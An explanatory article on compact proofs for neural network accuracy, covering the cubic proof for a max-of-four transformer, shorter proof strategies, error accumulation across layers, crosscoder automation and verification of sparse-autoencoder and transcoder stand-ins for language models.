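The paper's most successful shortcut is called the cubic proof because the computation it requires grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. For the input 12, 31, 50, 7, the network must score 50 higher than each of the 63 other answers to be correct.

1. Fix the largest number (50), the last number (7), and how many of the other positions hold something smaller than 50 (two).
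2. Replace the two smaller numbers with copies of one of them, which gives 12, 12, 50, 7 and 31, 31, 50, 7. Gross and colleagues prove that if both of these pass the remaining steps, the network is also right on the original input.
3. Assume the least favourable order for the first three numbers, and the most harmful contribution from the place table. The result then also covers inputs such as 31, 50, 12, 7.
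4. For each wrong answer, calculate an upper limit on its score minus the score of 50. The case passes if all 63 limits are below zero.
5. Count the inputs covered. With 50 as the largest number, 7 at the end and two smaller numbers, there are 50 cases to check. If all of them pass, they cover 3 × 50² = 7,500 inputs, because the 50 can be in any of three positions. If only 48 pass, they cover 3 × 48² = 6,912.

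Step 2 works because the head computes a weighted average, so mixing two numbers can't be worse than using only the more harmful one. The full argument is more complicated because replacing a number also changes how much attention the others receive. A simpler argument that allowed any division of attention would have to cover the case where the head ignores the largest number completely, so it could only prove an accuracy of at least 0%.

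Checking every combination takes 178,816 cases instead of 16,777,216 runs. With the tables calculated in advance, the number of operations falls from about 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) to about 2²⁵ (34 million). For a vocabulary of v, an input length of k and vectors of d numbers, the number of operations grows as v³k² instead of vᵏ⁺¹kd.

The cubic proof guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3%, which leaves about 787,000 inputs uncovered. The networks got only about 13,000 inputs wrong, so they are right on nearly all the uncovered ones. The proof can't establish this because its worst-case assumptions are too pessimistic.

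The same strategy worked for longer inputs. It proved accuracies of 94.1% for five numbers, 91.4% for ten and 88.4% for twenty, in under two minutes. Running the network on every input of twenty numbers would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3. For these longer inputs, the researchers could only estimate the true accuracy by sampling.

### Shorter proofs, weaker guarantees

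Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies, of which 100 are shorter than the cubic proof. The table gives average results for some of them on inputs of four numbers:

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic proof | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic proof | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, with a simplified attend table | 2²² | 67.5% |
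| The same, with a cruder limit on the error | 2²² | 28.4% |

The cubic proof checks combinations of three numbers: the largest, the last and one other. A sub-cubic proof can check only combinations of two, so it uses one worst case to cover all the numbers well below the largest. This works because those numbers receive little attention. If another number is too close to the largest, the proof counts the network's answer as wrong.

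The averaging trick reduces the error from treating related quantities separately. Suppose one part of a score is y and another is 10 − y, where y is between 0 and 10. The total is always 10, but adding the lowest value of each part gives 0, as though y were 0 and 10 at the same time. Moving the average of one part into the other before finding the lowest values avoids much of this error. In the sub-cubic proof, it doubled the guaranteed accuracy with about the same amount of computation.

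The attention a number receives depends almost entirely on its size and hardly at all on the last number in the input, so one list of 64 values describes most of the attend table. This simplification saves work for large vocabularies and long vectors, though not for networks this small. The researchers found no such shortcut for the copy table and had to multiply out its matrices in full, partly because they didn't understand how those matrices copy numbers.

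The accuracy a proof can guarantee depends heavily on how carefully it limits the leftover error. When the researchers simplified the direct table and used a crude limit, they could guarantee only 0.0003% accuracy, about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs, even though the direct table barely affects the networks' answers.

Shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees because simplifying a network discards true information about it. But among proofs of the same kind, the guarantee was stronger for networks that fitted the simplified description better. In the clearest case, fit accounted for 41% of the variation in the guarantee between networks. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations of a network. A tighter bound indicates a more accurate explanation, and a shorter proof indicates a simpler one. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026),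 in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose a more abstract framework that also scores explanations by faithfulness and complexity.

A short proof with a high bound is stronger evidence for an explanation than match accuracy. The proof assumes the worst possible value for everything the explanation omits, so the described mechanism must be enough to produce the guaranteed accuracy. A high bound alone doesn't show this, because running the network on every input gives the best bound without explaining anything.

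### How small errors accumulate

The attend table is a product of four matrices. Simplifying the table after multiplying them introduces only a small error. Gross and colleagues also tried simplifying each matrix first to save computation on the multiplication, but the worst-case error was then orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof gave no useful guarantee.

The real errors mostly cancel, but a proof can't rely on this unless someone can show why. If we add 100 errors that are each +1 or −1 at random, the total is typically about 10 in size, but the worst case is 100.

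Depth makes the problem worse, because each layer can magnify the errors of the layer before. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) expresses this as:

```
error after layer l  ≤  K × error after layer l-1  +  new error in layer l
```

K is the largest factor by which a layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. If K is 10 and each layer adds a new error of 0.01, the upper bound on the total error after four layers is 11.11.

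Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors cancel in a real network. They suggest that researchers may have to settle for arguments about the typical case, which might give realistic estimates for large networks but would no longer rule out a rare failure.

### Attempts on larger networks

Later researchers applied compact proofs to networks trained on group operations, which include clock arithmetic. *Interactions between crosscoder features* reports that a more detailed explanation of those networks gave a tighter bound without a longer proof. But people had to write each of these proofs by hand for a particular network and task.

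*Interactions between crosscoder features* describes a way to automate this. A crosscoder is a separate network that learns to describe the activations in many layers using one shared list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The proof traces these features through the layers and bounds the error at each layer. The main experiments used TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories.

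The bound for the whole model was too loose to guarantee anything, though the researchers consider it informative within a single MLP layer. Much of the difficulty arises because the proof treats each neuron's output as determined by one feature, when several features affect the same neuron. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature supplied on average only 30% of the total feature contribution to a neuron. Training with a penalty on the other features raised this to 80% but increased the error in reconstructing the activations by about 20%.

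With a weaker penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each second-layer neuron preserved 63% of the performance that the full reconstruction recovered, compared with 10% without the penalty. The trade-off looked similar in the Pythia models across three orders of magnitude in size. These are measurements on samples, so they suggest how future proofs might become tighter but don't prove anything about the larger models.

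### Proving that a readable stand-in is close

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, September 2026) sets a narrower goal for much larger models. Researchers often explain a language model through a more readable network that stands in for part of it. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a hidden state from a small number of active features, and a transcoder uses such features to imitate an MLP. Software gives each feature a label, such as "mold growth", based on the texts that activate it. The labels help explain the model only if the stand-in behaves like the part it replaces.

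Ladner and Althoff call a stand-in δ-equivalent to the model if their outputs stay within δ of each other over a whole set of hidden states. For a transcoder, the condition is:

```
for every h in the set:   largest entry of |MLP(h) - transcoder(h)|  ≤  δ
```

For a sparse autoencoder, we compare h with its reconstruction. Ladner and Althoff call a stand-in faithful if δ is small enough. Like match accuracy, this criterion compares only outputs, so it is weaker than causal faithfulness.

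To build the set, they paraphrase a sentence, record the hidden states for one word, and find the smallest and largest value of each number in those states. These ranges form a box containing all the recorded hidden states and everything between them. The verification tool CORA then calculates a region that must contain every possible difference between the two outputs. If the region fits within δ, the condition holds for all of the infinitely many points in the box.

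Calculating ranges before subtracting them can make the result too loose. If x is between 1 and 3, simple range arithmetic puts x − x anywhere between −2 and 2, although it is always 0. Ladner and Althoff avoid much of this looseness by finding a linear approximation of each network and subtracting the approximations before calculating the final range.

They prove that whenever their algorithm accepts a δ, the condition holds throughout the box. Lean checks the steps they added to make the method computationally feasible for stand-ins with tens of thousands of features, but the proof depends on CORA itself being sound.

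The experiments covered five open-weight models with 124 million to 2.6 billion parameters, one layer at a time. For a sparse autoencoder at layer 1 of Llama 3.2 1B, with one word replaced by a synonym, the median verified δ was 0.225. A search for points with large differences found a median difference of 0.055, so the smallest valid δ typically lies between the two. When another model freely rephrased the sentence, the figures rose to 1.935 and 0.187. The stand-ins generally became less accurate in later layers. In GPT-2, both the verified δ and the differences found by the search rose, so the verifier's looseness alone can't explain the trend.

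Ladner and Althoff also searched for points in the boxes that change which features are most active. After a one-word replacement, the overlap between the 20 strongest features before and after fell to 0.27 in the worst layer of GPT-2's sparse autoencoder, meaning eight or nine of the 20 remained. However, a point inside a box may not match any actual sentence. In their main example, about culturing a sample in a laboratory, they replaced "someone" with "somebody" and then searched the box for a point where the biology features disappeared, so the example doesn't show that the replacement alone would have misled a human auditor.

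GPT-2 itself predicted a different next token for 21% of the one-word paraphrases, so a faithful stand-in should sometimes change its features too.

Training the stand-in to stay close throughout the box reduced the verified δ by about 90% at layer 6 of GPT-2 and lowered the average number of active features from 74 to 14. Even so, only two or three of the 20 strongest features could be proved to stay among the strongest. For very small boxes, extending 0.01 in each direction, the retrained stand-in did worse than the original, with a median δ of about 30 instead of 11.

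Nobody has yet combined these results into a proof about a whole language model. Doing so would require the output range of each block of layers to fit inside the box for the next block. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the boxes are about five times too small. They also come from sampled paraphrases, so a new paraphrase could fall outside them. The study shows that several existing stand-ins are unreliable and that current verifiers can't handle complete models. It doesn't prove that faithful explanations are impossible, despite its title.

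### What a proved accuracy bound leaves out

The 95.3% guarantee applies to inputs of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, all equally likely. The proof doesn't cover some of these inputs, and it would give no guarantee if someone chose only from those. Because the calculation identifies which groups of inputs the proof covers, the researchers can also work out a bound for a different mix of the same inputs, but not for inputs outside the set, such as those with five numbers.

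The general argument also uses exact real numbers, while computers round them. Gross and colleagues expect that existing methods can limit the effect of rounding, but they leave this for later work. They also only sketch some of the arguments behind the sub-cubic proofs.

A network with 99.9% accuracy on the 16,777,216 inputs would still be wrong on about 16,777 of them, and those inputs could all share one feature, such as containing a particular number. This hardly matters for a network that finds the largest of four numbers, but if a network approved or blocked dangerous requests, someone who knew the shared feature could exploit it every time. Ruling this out would require proving that the network never makes a certain kind of mistake, which is harder than proving that its average accuracy is high.

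The theorem also requires a precise definition of a right answer. "The largest number in the input" takes one line to formalise, and the method can use any other precisely defined score. Nobody has such a definition of an honest answer or harmless advice. Developers could instead prove that another model would always rate the network's answers above 90%, but that theorem would only be about the ratings. People would still have to judge whether the rating model can recognise a dishonest answer.
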